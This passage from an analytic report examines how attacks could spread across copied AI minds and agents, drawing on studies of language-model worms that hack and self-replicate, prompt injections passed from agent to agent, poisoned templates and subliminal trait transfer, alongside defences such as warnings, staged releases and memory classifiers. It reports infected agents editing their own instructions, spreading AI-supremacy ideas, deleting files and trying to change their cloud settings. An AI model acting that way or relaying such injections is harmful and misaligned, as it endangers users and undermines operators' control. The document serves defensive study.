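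The prototype could also use flaws that became public after its model's training had ended. On three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, it used published information about the flaws to gain full control in 41 of 67 attempts. WannaCry's victims had about two months to install the patch before the attack. A worm that can use a flaw within days of its announcement would leave much less time to patch.

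However, the prototype was slow, taking about five days to reach half of the 33 machines. Each target required hundreds of calls to the language model, and only 44 percent of takeover attempts succeeded, though later copies could retry machines that earlier copies had failed to take over. The number of infected machines also grew roughly linearly at first, not exponentially, so additional copies did little to speed up the outbreak.

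The test favoured the worm because every machine had at least one usable weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. A real company's network would have many machines that the worm could not enter and boundaries that it would have to cross. But the model was fairly small and dated from 2025, and most failed takeovers came from errors in the code it wrote, which newer models make less often. The researchers expect the time needed to shrink as models and hardware improve.

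Distance did not stop another such attack. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that an open model with 27 billion parameters copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents, exploiting a different flaw at each step. The targets were simple, so the result mainly shows that a small model can adapt to some variety in its targets without human help.

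Lie notes that the same technology can help defenders find and repair weaknesses. It is uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, but a small group of experts surveyed in GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* thought attackers would. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm attack would cause at least $10 billion of damage (roughly the scale of NotPetya) in 2026 about tripled when they assumed that such a capability became widely available.

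### The hardware an AI worm needs

A worm that relies on a language model also needs somewhere to run the model. The prototype's model needed a large graphics processor (GPU), and only 5 of the 33 machines represented computers with one. Infected machines without a GPU could still attack others, but had to send their requests to a machine that could run the model. In the main experiment, a shared pool of processors did this work, so a worm that starts with a single suitable machine may spread more slowly than reported. In a separate test, the prototype installed the model on a captured GPU machine and launched a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

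Moving the model also takes time. A 200-gigabyte model is about half a billion times the size of Slammer's packet and takes nearly half an hour to cross a one-gigabit connection. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites security experts who doubt that such worms are an immediate threat, because sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would attract attention. This objection is weaker for small models. At four bits per parameter, a 27-billion-parameter model needs only about 14 gigabytes, which the same connection can carry in two minutes.

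Zhou and Freeman (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, investigated whether such a worm could spread without powerful processors. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* concludes that small models may be months away from being able to spread across smart ovens, television boxes and similar devices. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps needed to replicate, but made mistakes when they had to carry out the whole sequence. A more capable model, GLM-5.2, completed the sequence in simplified tests, and the researchers expect small models to match it by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

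*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives more detail on two of the tests. In one, GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated Android devices in four out of five trials. The devices had a maintenance port that required no password, so the result is an upper limit on what the model could do against protected ones. In the other, the team linked 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

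At that rate, the boxes would generate about 34,000 tokens a day. If attacking one new device took 300 calls to the model, each producing 500 tokens, the work would take about four and a half days. This fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that such a worm might double only every few days. A worm that doubled every three days could still grow from one infected device to a million in two months. It would have no central point that anyone could shut off, but defenders would have weeks to act.

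### Copies in a few large data centres

If a million copies of one template ran in a few large data centres, nightly shutdowns would offer little protection, because the servers would run around the clock, as many of Slammer's victims did. A large address space would not slow an attacker much either, since the attacker could use whatever directory the copies used to find one another.

Congestion would probably not slow a small attack. Sending an attack about the size of Code Red, which was 4 kilobytes long, to a million copies would take 4 gigabytes of traffic, which a single 10-gigabit connection could carry in just over three seconds. An AI worm on an ordinary network has to bring a model with it or find one nearby, but every machine that runs a copied mind already has one. A shortage of suitable hardware would slow a worm on television boxes to a doubling every few days, but there would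 be no such shortage in a building full of processors designed to run these minds.

The prototype worm needed days because it had to work out a separate attack for almost every machine. That delay might also disappear against identical copies, since an attacker would have to find a working method only once. Finding it might take a week, but reusing it on the next million copies might take a few seconds.

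Boundaries between organisations are more likely to survive. Competing companies would have commercial reasons to keep their systems apart, and they might also use different templates, so an attack that worked on one company's copies could fail on another's. A model-guided attack might adapt to the second template, but that would take time. Inside each company, however, the attack could spread quickly among machines configured to trust one another, as NotPetya did.

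Such boundaries help more when there are more of them. England's health service was divided among 236 trusts and nearly 8,000 GP practices, so each new organisation WannaCry entered put only a small part of the service at risk. If five companies each ran a fifth of the million copies, an attack would expose another 200,000 copies each time it spread to a new company.

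## Attacks that reach every copy from one source

A worm reaches each new victim from a machine it has already infected, so a boundary between two organisations can delay it. Some attacks instead reach all their victims from a single point. Epidemiologists make the same distinction. If sewage gets into a village well, everyone who drinks from it may fall ill, even if they never meet. Columbia University's *Types of Epidemic* contrasts such common-source outbreaks with person-to-person spread, whose growth depends on R₀.

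In a common-source outbreak, distance between victims gives no protection. Households at opposite ends of a village are equally at risk if both use the same contaminated well, while a family next door to a sick one is safe if it gets its water elsewhere.

Case numbers also grow differently when an outbreak comes from a single source than when it spreads from person to person. The CDC, the American public health agency, teaches investigators to look for this difference by plotting cases by date. After a single exposure, such as one contaminated meal, cases rise quickly to a peak and then tail off, mostly within one incubation period. Person-to-person spread typically produces a series of progressively taller peaks, about one incubation period apart. Real outbreaks rarely fit either pattern exactly.

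A small change to the worm equation explains why. Suppose that each of N members uses a contaminated source at an average rate of a per unit of time, and that one use is enough to cause infection. The number infected, I, then grows at the rate

dI/dt = a(N − I),

which gives I = N(1 − e^(−at)) if nobody is infected at the start. A worm's growth rate is also multiplied by I, because every victim helps to find the next. Without that factor there is no doubling phase. Growth is fastest at the start, and half the population is infected after ln 2 / a, whether it has a thousand members or a billion. Keeping victims away from one another saves nobody. The outbreak stops only when somebody closes the source or people stop using it.

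### Three bad software updates

The largest recent example in software was an accident. The security company CrowdStrike sells a program, called a sensor, that watches for attacks on the computer it runs on. On 19 July 2024, the company sent its sensors a faulty file that made Windows computers crash. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), it released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimates in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That is an average of 109,000 a minute, about 50 times the Code Red worm's peak rate, even though the fault did not spread from computer to computer.

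A computer was at risk only if it ran Windows with version 7.11 or later of the sensor and was online to receive the file during those 78 minutes.

CrowdStrike's update hit less than 1 percent of all Windows machines but caused wide disruption because many of the company's customers run critical services. Recovery took far longer than the damage. Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but did not restart the computers that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99 percent of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

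In the SolarWinds case, hackers corrupted an update on purpose. SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. The hackers, whom the United States has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the automated system that assembled Orion. In October 2019 they began testing whether they could insert their own code, but they sent malicious updates to customers only between March and June 2020, according to SecurityWeek. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded them. The security firm FireEye alerted SolarWinds on 12 December, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, so the malicious code went unnoticed for almost nine months.

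The hackers broke into only a small share of the networks they could have reached. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* estimates that they hacked fewer than 100 customers, and notes that some of the 18,000 could not have been affected. CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*, an interview with the company's chief executive, cites a White House official's count of about 100 private organisations and nine federal agencies. Both counts are less than 1 percent of those who downloaded the update. The hackers may have held back because each intrusion took work and increased the risk of discovery.

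NotPetya spread first from a common source and then by contagion. It entered companies' networks through a corrupted update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used for their taxes. A multinational company could be infected through a single Ukrainian office.

A contagion that starts from a common source can skip much of its slow early growth. If a corrupted update first infects 1,000 copies in a well-mixed population of a million, the attack needs only about 10 doublings to reach half of them, instead of the 20 it would need from a single copy. Those 1,000 copies may also be in many separate networks, so the contagion has fewer boundaries to cross.

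### The template as a common source

Copies of a digital mind have a common source, the template, and any change to it reaches each copy when that copy next loads. Suppose every copy reloads once a day, at times spread evenly over the day. The change will reach half the copies in 12 hours and all of them in 24, however many there are. An operator who restores the template after 78 minutes, the time CrowdStrike took to withdraw its file, will limit the damage to about 5 percent of the copies. If the operator sends every new version straight to the running copies, the change could reach nearly all of them within minutes.

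Replacing corrupted copies could be easier than repairing crashed computers, but the operator needs a clean template and has to know when the tampering began. If nobody notices for nine months, the copies' memories from that period may be unreliable, and deleting those memories would destroy nine months of work.

An attack might also disable the technicians needed to repair the damage. Humans restarted the computers that crashed in July 2024, but in an economy where digital minds do most of the work, the technicians might be copies of the same template as the victims.

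### One-to-many attacks and the copy clan

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that cyberattacks might tend to be "one-to-many assaults", either because many targets share a vulnerability and sending an attack to all of them takes little effort, or because many targets depend on the same infrastructure. They think rare but very destructive events could account for a large part of the expected damage.

Sharing a vulnerability doesn't by itself increase the average damage. Suppose 1,000 systems each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a year. If they fail independently, about ten fail each year, and they will almost certainly never all fail together. If they instead share one flaw that has a 1 percent chance each year of disabling them all, the average is still ten a year, but most years have no failures and occasionally all 1,000 fail at once. Losing them all at once is worse if surviving systems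 normally help restore the others.

The average damage could change as well. Attackers would put more effort into finding a flaw that exposes a million copies than one that exposes ten. But an operator can examine a single template more closely than a thousand different ones, and one repair can protect every copy. So it is unclear whether a uniform population would suffer more damage in the long run, though its worst losses would probably be larger.

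The SolarWinds case suggests another limit, which is that attackers who can reach many victims may exploit only a few. If the SolarWinds hackers held back because they lacked labour, future attackers could use copied minds of their own to do the extra work. But more labour would not help much if the hackers held back because they feared discovery.

Bostrom and Shulman also argue that an attacker could experiment on an exact copy of a digital mind to find its psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack and then use it on the entire "copy clan". A swindler usually gets one chance with a human victim, and a victim who sees through the story may warn others. With a private copy, the attacker can reset the mind after each failure and try again. If one message in 10,000 would work, the attacker can expect to find it after about 10,000 tries, without any defender seeing them.

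To rehearse an attack, the attacker needs a copy to practise on. Anyone can download today's open-weight AI models, but people can normally use closed ones only through the developer's service, where the developer can watch for repeated attempts. An attacker who stole the template could practise outside that service. Bostrom and Shulman worry that a state could lose much of its wealth through a single theft of the valuable knowledge in its digital minds. Such a theft could also give the attacker a copy to practise on.

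The argument also assumes that what works on one copy will work on the others, even though their inputs and memories differ. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that an AI agent might behave completely differently after several rounds of interaction than it did at the start, so they recommend long simulations over single-prompt tests. A false invoice that fools a newly started copy might not fool one that has spent a month investigating fraud. The copy-clan argument is therefore strongest for copies that have just started or that do the same job under the same instructions, and weaker for copies that have run separately for years.

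Differences in memory may give only partial protection. The attacker can give the practice copy many different histories and choose a message that works with most of them. Even a message that works on only 30 percent of a million copies would compromise 300,000, and the attacker can then look for another that works on some of the rest. Differences in memory also would not help against a corrupted template, or against most flaws in the software that runs the copies, which attackers could practice exploiting by installing the same version on their own machines.

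### Do similar AI systems fail together?

Today's AI systems offer a partial test of how far similar minds share weaknesses. Reid and colleagues call it "monoculture collapse" when several agents fail on the same input because they run on the same or similar models. This can happen even if the agents do not influence one another. In a hypothetical example, five agents built from one model check transactions for fraud, and all five miss a new scheme because the model misreads certain wording. Their agreement then makes the system more confident that the transactions are legitimate.

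Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with the 33 percent expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 percent, compared with an expected 13 percent. Two closely related Llama models from Meta gave the same answer to 97 percent of the questions they both got wrong. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that trend continues, models will become less varied as they improve.

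*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree more often than chance would predict simply because they all get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Kim and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting only questions that both models get wrong. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would often choose the same one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, which can raise the correlations. Forecasters who independently gave every event a 50 percent chance would have perfectly correlated errors. The models may also have seen some of the answers during training.

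In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a better baseline, comparing how often two models gave the same wrong answer with how often other models did so on the same questions. They also estimated how similarly the models write by measuring how well their responses to 100 open-ended prompts compress together, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. On all ten sets of test questions, pairs that wrote less alike tended to share fewer wrong answers, though the relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22.

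They then chose groups of five models for their diversity and had each group answer by majority vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups not chosen for diversity. Diversity therefore removed only about one error in ten. Tieman and Markou think the benefit is small partly because today's models differ so little.

All three sets of results concern ordinary mistakes, and models that make the same mistakes might not fall for the same attacks. The studies also compared different models, whereas copies of one template should respond even more similarly to the same input. Still, the results suggest that using templates from several companies gives less protection than the number of companies would imply.

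### Staged releases, checks and older versions

An operator who releases an update in stages gives it to a small group first, watches for problems and then extends it to the rest. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its sensor this way, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. The faulty file went through a separate channel for rapid updates, which had no stages. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of the machines first and noticed the crashes before continuing, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since promised to stage these updates too.

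Releasing an update in stages helps only if the harm appears before the next stage begins. A crash is obvious within minutes, but SolarWinds' malicious code went unnoticed for almost nine months. Few operators would wait that long between stages. An attacker who altered a template could also program the change to stay inactive until a date when every copy would have it.

Checking a template before loading it could catch a hidden change, but only if the check covers the step where the change was made. A copy could compare its template with a digital fingerprint published by the developer to reveal any later tampering. This would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the hackers altered Orion before the company released it. A separate team that built the program from the same source code and compared the results would have had a better chance of finding the change. Hidden changes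 are harder to find in an AI model, because nobody can read its weights line by line. Testers have to rely largely on its behaviour, and a change that responds only to a rare trigger will pass any test that doesn't include the trigger.

Checks can also fail by accident. CrowdStrike checked its files with an automated program, but a bug in the program let the faulty file through. The company trusted the check partly because earlier files of the same type had caused no trouble.

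Copies of a template are poor judges of it because they are likely to share its blind spots. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading another model marks wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake, and therefore overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own company. Bostrom and Shulman propose that earlier saved states of a digital mind could review later changes and veto them. A state saved before the tampering would not contain the attacker's change, but it would still have any older weakness. An attacker who had tested changes on that earlier state might find one it would approve.

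Keeping some copies on an older version limits the damage if the other defences fail. If 10 percent of copies stay on the previous version, a corrupted new template cannot reach them, and they can continue essential work and help restore the rest. But the older version has to predate the tampering. A SolarWinds customer who always stayed one update behind could still have installed malicious code months before anyone discovered it.

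The older copies also have to be out of reach of faster updates. CrowdStrike let customers run the sensor one or two versions behind, but the faulty file went to every version from 7.11 onward. Version 7.11 was already almost five months old, so staying slightly behind probably protected few customers.

All these defences can delay an urgent repair. After the CrowdStrike outage, CIS's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* noted that customers could pause the rapid updates, but their sensors would then become less effective over time. Copies on an older version likewise keep any flaws that the new one repairs, and publishing the repair may help attackers find those flaws.

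If a staged release takes a day, the delay does the most harm when an attack spreads over hours, as Code Red did. It matters little when an attack takes a month or is over in minutes.

Suppose one update in 10,000 would disable every copy that loads it. Releasing an update to a million copies at once would then disable 100 copies on average. By that measure, an operator should skip the stages whenever waiting would lose more than 100 copies to an attack. But that average comes from a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing all million copies, so it could still make sense to hold some copies back in an emergency. Attackers would also have a reason to target any channel that bypasses the stages, and might create an emergency so that the operator uses it.

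Stages can be short, though. The CrowdStrike file crashed computers when they loaded it, so a ten-minute trial on a few thousand machines would probably have revealed the fault.

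## How attacks spread between AI agents in experiments

Releasing updates in stages doesn't protect against an attack that travels in messages between running copies. Such an attack has to pass through one copy to reach the next, so its speed depends on how often copies exchange messages and how often an exchange passes the attack on. Researchers can already measure both with AI agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out tasks over many steps.

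### How text can act as an infection

A language model receives both its instructions and everything it reads as text, and it doesn't reliably tell the two apart. An agent may therefore treat part of a message or document as an instruction. For that text to spread between agents, each agent has to read it, act on it, store it and pass it on. Storage matters because many agents remember nothing from their last session except what is in their files. If each of the four steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, the full cycle succeeds 41 percent of the time.

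These experiments are the closest existing test of contagion between copied minds. Agents that run on the same model are copies of one template, and unlike machines infected by the Slammer worm, they can refuse, forget or misunderstand. But an emulated person would presumably not adopt a new goal just because a stranger told them to in a note, so the rates measured in today's agents may not apply to other kinds of digital mind.

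### The first simulations

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated up to a million agents that all ran on the same small model, LLaVA-1.5. In each round, a random half of the agents questioned the other half. The attack spread through an image that infected agents tended to pick from their stored images and show to their partners, whose software then stored it too. Gu and colleagues report that the image spread from one agent to nearly all of the million agents in 27 to 31 rounds.

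Let c be the share of agents that carry the image, β the chance that an infected questioner infects its partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent recovers in a given round. Then

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

The first term is halved because an infected agent asks the questions in only half of the rounds, so R₀ is β/(2γ) instead of β/γ. Gu and colleagues show that a defence will end the outbreak if it makes β no greater than 2γ, which brings R₀ to 1 or less. Because the agents are well mixed, the attack would take only about 14 more rounds to spread through a billion of them than through a million.

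The reported speed is hard to reconcile with these rules. The number infected can grow by at most half per round on average, so a single infection should take about 34 rounds to reach a million. The early spread may have been much faster than average by chance, or the run may have started with more than one carrier.

*Agent Smith* is better evidence about how contact between agents spreads an attack than about how easily agents are persuaded. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that in attacks like this, the software around the model stores incoming material word for word, so the attack doesn't have to persuade any agent.

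The attack in Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) spread through text instead of images. It was a prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in material that an AI system reads, and it made each agent pass the instructions on. In groups of 10 to 50 agents, infections followed a logistic curve. Two defences used together stopped every attack in their tests.

### Six agents on a programming team

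The mind-virus experiments of Papadopoulos and colleagues come closer to persuasion, because the infected agents spread an idea through ordinary conversation. In the first set-up, six agents had 30 turns each. Five took programming tasks from a shared queue, worked on shared files and could send one another private messages. The sixth started with the planted idea and could only send messages.

At the end, each of the five agents learned that its working memory was about to be erased and had one turn to save whatever mattered to it. Another model then scored each agent's memory file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, given for clear advocacy of the idea, counted as an infection, so merely playing along would not count.

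Most of the ideas failed to spread when the infected agent could write to only one other agent, so that an idea had to pass from agent to agent. They spread much better when the infected agent could write to everyone, but largely because it contacted its victims directly, acting as a common source.

*Corrupting Ties* (2026) injected biases into networks of decision-making agents and found that dense connections limited how far a bias spread. One likely reason is that an agent with many partners also hears from many unbiased ones. A bias introduced at the centre of a network had far more influence than one introduced at the edge. Hubs play a similar role in the spread of disease.

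Whether an idea spread also depended on its content. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested two mostly harmless causes, the welfare of whales and of AI systems, and two harmful ones, the dominance of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. The mostly harmless ideas generally spread in every model tested. AI supremacy spread in DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

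Agents that adopted a belief in AI supremacy rarely did anything truly harmful. In one of 20 trials, an agent tried to change the settings of the cloud computer it was running on. Infected agents more often saved the text where later sessions would find it, or discussed how to convert or exclude agents that had not joined them.

### Brief meetings and the 1/p rule

A team that talks continuously can keep reinforcing an idea. To test how attacks spread through a large, loose network, Papadopoulos and colleagues set up a chain of brief meetings between two agents at a time. Each agent had its own computer and up to ten turns. It then lost all memory of the conversation except what it had written to its files. One of these files contained its standing instructions, which it could edit. Infected agents then met new, uninfected ones.

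A successful attack would soon produce too many infected agents to simulate, so the researchers ran the same number of meetings in each generation and divided them among the agents infected in the previous generation. The fraction of meetings that led to a new infection is an estimate of p, the chance of infection per meeting.

If an infected agent meets k clean agents, it infects kp of them on average, so R = kp. The outbreak tends to grow exponentially if

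k > 1/p.

With an infection chance of 16 percent, the threshold is 6.25 meetings, so an agent would have to meet at least seven others before an outbreak could grow. Even with seven meetings, which gives an R of 1.12, an outbreak that starts with one agent will die out by chance about three times in four if the meetings are independent.

The measured rates were mostly higher. They come from tests in which the attack made agents do things such as advertise a cryptocurrency, delete a user's files or run an unknown installation script.

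| Where the infected agent kept the attack | Chance of infecting the next agent | Meetings needed for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by the researchers in the first agent's instructions | 61% | more than 1.6 |
| In its standing instructions | 55% | more than 1.8 |
| In some other file | 17% | more than 5.9 |

About 88 percent of later infections were in the agents' standing instructions, which makes the average chance of transmission about 50 percent per meeting and the threshold for spread about two meetings. Agents that kept the attack in another file usually failed to infect their partners because they never sent it, not because the partners refused it. An agent that cannot edit its own instructions may therefore be much less contagious.

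These rates are for attacks the researchers selected for their ability to spread, so a typical message would spread far less. All four actions they chose for the main tests spread through Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. An attempt to make agents leak secrets failed completely on Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

Ideas could last for ten meetings, but many changed because each agent retold them in its own words. A call for AI rights became a vague promise to treat the next mind as real, and a belief in American dominance became concern for the computer system on which the agents ran. The weakened versions spread just as well as the originals, so an attack can keep spreading after it stops serving the attacker's purpose.

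*AgentWorm* (2026) applies similar arithmetic to 40,000 agents that each contact five others per cycle, using success rates from its own tests. Cleaned agents can catch the attack again, so the infected share settles at a steady level. If operators clean 5 percent of infected agents per cycle, the model's R₀ is between 21 and 32, and the infected share settles above 95 percent. If they clean half, R₀ falls to roughly 1.6 to 2.4, and the infected share settles between a third and three fifths. This projection assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts and the same chance of infection.

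### What makes agents resist

More capable models are not always safer. In the chain of meetings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune. Even the first agent, which had the attack in its own instructions, deleted it and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, though less so when its standing instructions were blank. But GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy on the programming team, was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to attacks that demanded an action.

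Agents with no tasks and no defined role were the easiest to infect. Giving them tasks reduced the spread, mainly because infected agents focused on their work and failed to pass the attack on. Agents were also more suspicious of messages that seemed to come from a social network. A busy population of copies might therefore resist attacks better than the idle agents in many of these tests.

The strongest protection was still the brief warning, which described self-spreading ideas and told the agent not to comply with them. It stopped the action attacks completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues then ran 15 rounds of automated search for an attack that could get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, but none of the more than 150 candidates spread beyond one agent. Some warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the attack from their files, so resistance could spread between agents too.

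The warning probably works so well because these attacks had to include an open request to be passed on. An attack that could spread without such a request might evade the warning, and the researchers do not rule out a more sophisticated attack that gets an agent to ignore its instructions.

Other defences lower the chance of infection without removing it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of prompt injection on a system of six agents and found that four changes to the system's design cut the success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. If these were chances of infection per meeting, each infected agent would need about 24 meetings, instead of just over three, for an outbreak to grow. The changes would then stop an outbreak among agents with ten contacts each, but not among agents with a hundred.

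Real networks have so far been harder to infect than the chain. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small version of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They searched for a message that would spread through it by persuasion alone and found none. Unrelated posts diluted the attack, and agents that reposted it weakened it further. They also examined 1.4 million posts from the real Moltbook, up to March 2026. About 2,000 looked like attempts to start a self-spreading idea, but none clearly spread from agent to agent. In the most prominent case, seven accounts that posted in sync produced most of the activity. Some other agents joined in but stopped soon after the seven did, as one would expect if the attack came from a common source and wasn't spreading between agents.

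### Files passed between 30 assistants

An attack can spread between AI agents through the files their users share. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each person has a private assistant that cannot message the other assistants. People ask their assistants to read and write ordinary files, then share the files. An assistant that reads an infected file may save the attack in its memory and later include it in a new file, which somebody else's assistant then reads.

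The researchers tested four models in 36 small groups of 3 to 12 assistants, each starting with one infected file. They also ran each model in three populations of 30 assistants, with three infected files and up to 60 time steps. All assistants in a run used the same model.

| Model | Average share infected, small groups | Share infected, 30 assistants | Chance of infection after reading an infected file | Test runs needed to develop the attack |
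|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% | 69% | 4,002 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% | 76% | 372 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 90–100% | 94% | 109 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% | 100% | 932 |

Limiting the attacks to harmful instructions reduced infections only slightly among the weaker models. With only goals that threatened security, such as disabling alerts or sending data to an outsider, the share of agents infected in small groups fell from 38 to 27 percent for Luna, but only from 98 to 91 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

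In these tests, infected assistants sent each new file to the attacker's server, which added a clean copy of the attack and returned the file. In a version without the server, tested on another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a single file infected only 21 percent of assistants, mainly because infected assistants often left the attack out of what they wrote. Operators could block access to the server by allowing assistants to contact only approved addresses.

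In the larger populations, the number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two steps. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, growth was not exponential because assistants exchanged files only when their users' work required it and because fewer uninfected assistants remained over time. Assistants infected in the first 15 steps each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model, but this average (R) then fell below 1.

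The first reason, rare contact, explains the slow spread better than it explains the linear growth. The 30 assistants shared about 190 tasks over 60 steps, so each got one task every nine or ten steps on average. That fits the typical delay of about ten steps between an assistant's infection and the infections it caused. In *Agent Smith*, by contrast, every agent had a conversation in every round. Rare contact lengthens the doubling time, but growth can still be exponential at first.

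The small population probably explains much of the straight line. Growing from three infected assistants to 30 takes only 3.3 doublings. As infected files became more common, fewer clean assistants were left to read them, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

The difference would be much greater in a larger population. Suppose a million assistants mixed freely, each infecting about 1.7 others after ten steps. Three infections would grow to a million in about 250 steps, or about ten days if each step lasted an hour. At one new infection every two steps, the outbreak would take two million steps, or more than 200 years. A test on 30 assistants cannot show which of these is closer to the truth, because it is too small for the early growth to continue for long.

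Transmission was also very uneven. Just over half of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most contagious fifth caused 69 percent of the traced infections. A single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 steps. Screening the most widely read files could therefore prevent a large share of infections. But resetting an infected assistant would not end an outbreak, because the files it had written would remain in circulation and could infect it again.

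Checking what assistants store may help more. The researchers gave a small classifier 104 infected memories, and it flagged all of them. At first it also flagged all 24 harmless memories that contained instructions, such as a user's request to confirm the total before ordering. When they had it check instead whether the instructions seemed to come from someone other than the user, it flagged only four of the 24 and still flagged every infected memory from the main attack.

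The 60 to 100 percent figures are not estimates of what would happen in an ordinary office. The researchers put considerable effort into the attack, arranged the file sharing so that outbreaks would neither die out immediately nor infect everyone too easily, and ran each model only once per population. There is some evidence that such attacks can arise without a person designing them from the start. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report that self-copying prompt injections emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, though OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools.

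### Does sameness help an attack to spread?

The experiments with messages and files do not show whether an attack passes more easily between two copies of the same template than between two different models. Each population in *Share-Borne AI Virus* used a single model. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that attacks developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too, so an attack does not need a shared template to work. They did not test whether a shared template makes an attack more likely to succeed.

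The best evidence that sameness can matter comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and train a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then names cats as its favourite animal more often, although the lists it was trained on never mention them.

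Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises their explanation, which is that training a student to imitate a teacher with the same starting weights moves the student's weights in a similar direction to the teacher's. The change that made the teacher love cats also slightly affects its choice of numbers. A student with the same starting weights can most easily reproduce those choices through a similar change to its own weights, but in a different model the same numbers may correspond to something else.

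Later experiments mostly found that traits transfer much better when the teacher and student share a base model. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model. The Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions improved a student's letter counting by 17 percentage points in one test and 33 in another. A student with a different base model gained almost nothing. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

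However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found some transfer even between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. Transfer could work better in one direction than in the other.

The effect can be fragile even between matching models. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains only a small add-on and takes less compute. It also usually weakened or vanished if the student's standing instructions changed after training. But *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that ordinary paraphrased text could also carry a preference between matching models. A student's liking for dolphins rose by 18 percentage points even when the text contradicted that preference, so removing suspicious content from training data may not be enough to prevent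 the transfer.

In all these experiments, training changed the student's weights. Copies that only exchange messages do not change one another's weights, so subliminal learning would affect them only if an operator trained them, or their template, on what other copies had written. A template trained this way would become a common source for the copies made from it.

A related effect can occur without training. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave one agent text that biased it towards a concept without mentioning it. The bias spread through a network of six agents, weakening with distance but not disappearing. A warning about requests to pass something on would probably not stop this, because the text need not contain one. Researchers would have to compare networks of one model with networks of several to find out whether the bias spreads more easily between copies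 of the same model.

### One template, two outcomes

A shared template also gives every copy much the same resistance to attack. The 1/p rule treats each meeting as a separate chance of infection, but an average infection chance can hide that some templates almost always accept an attack and others almost always refuse it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* warns that shared prompts and common model versions can make failures cluster. An infection chance of 50 percent averaged over ten models could mean that five are defenceless and five are immune. A population made entirely of one of these models would then have either a severe outbreak or none.

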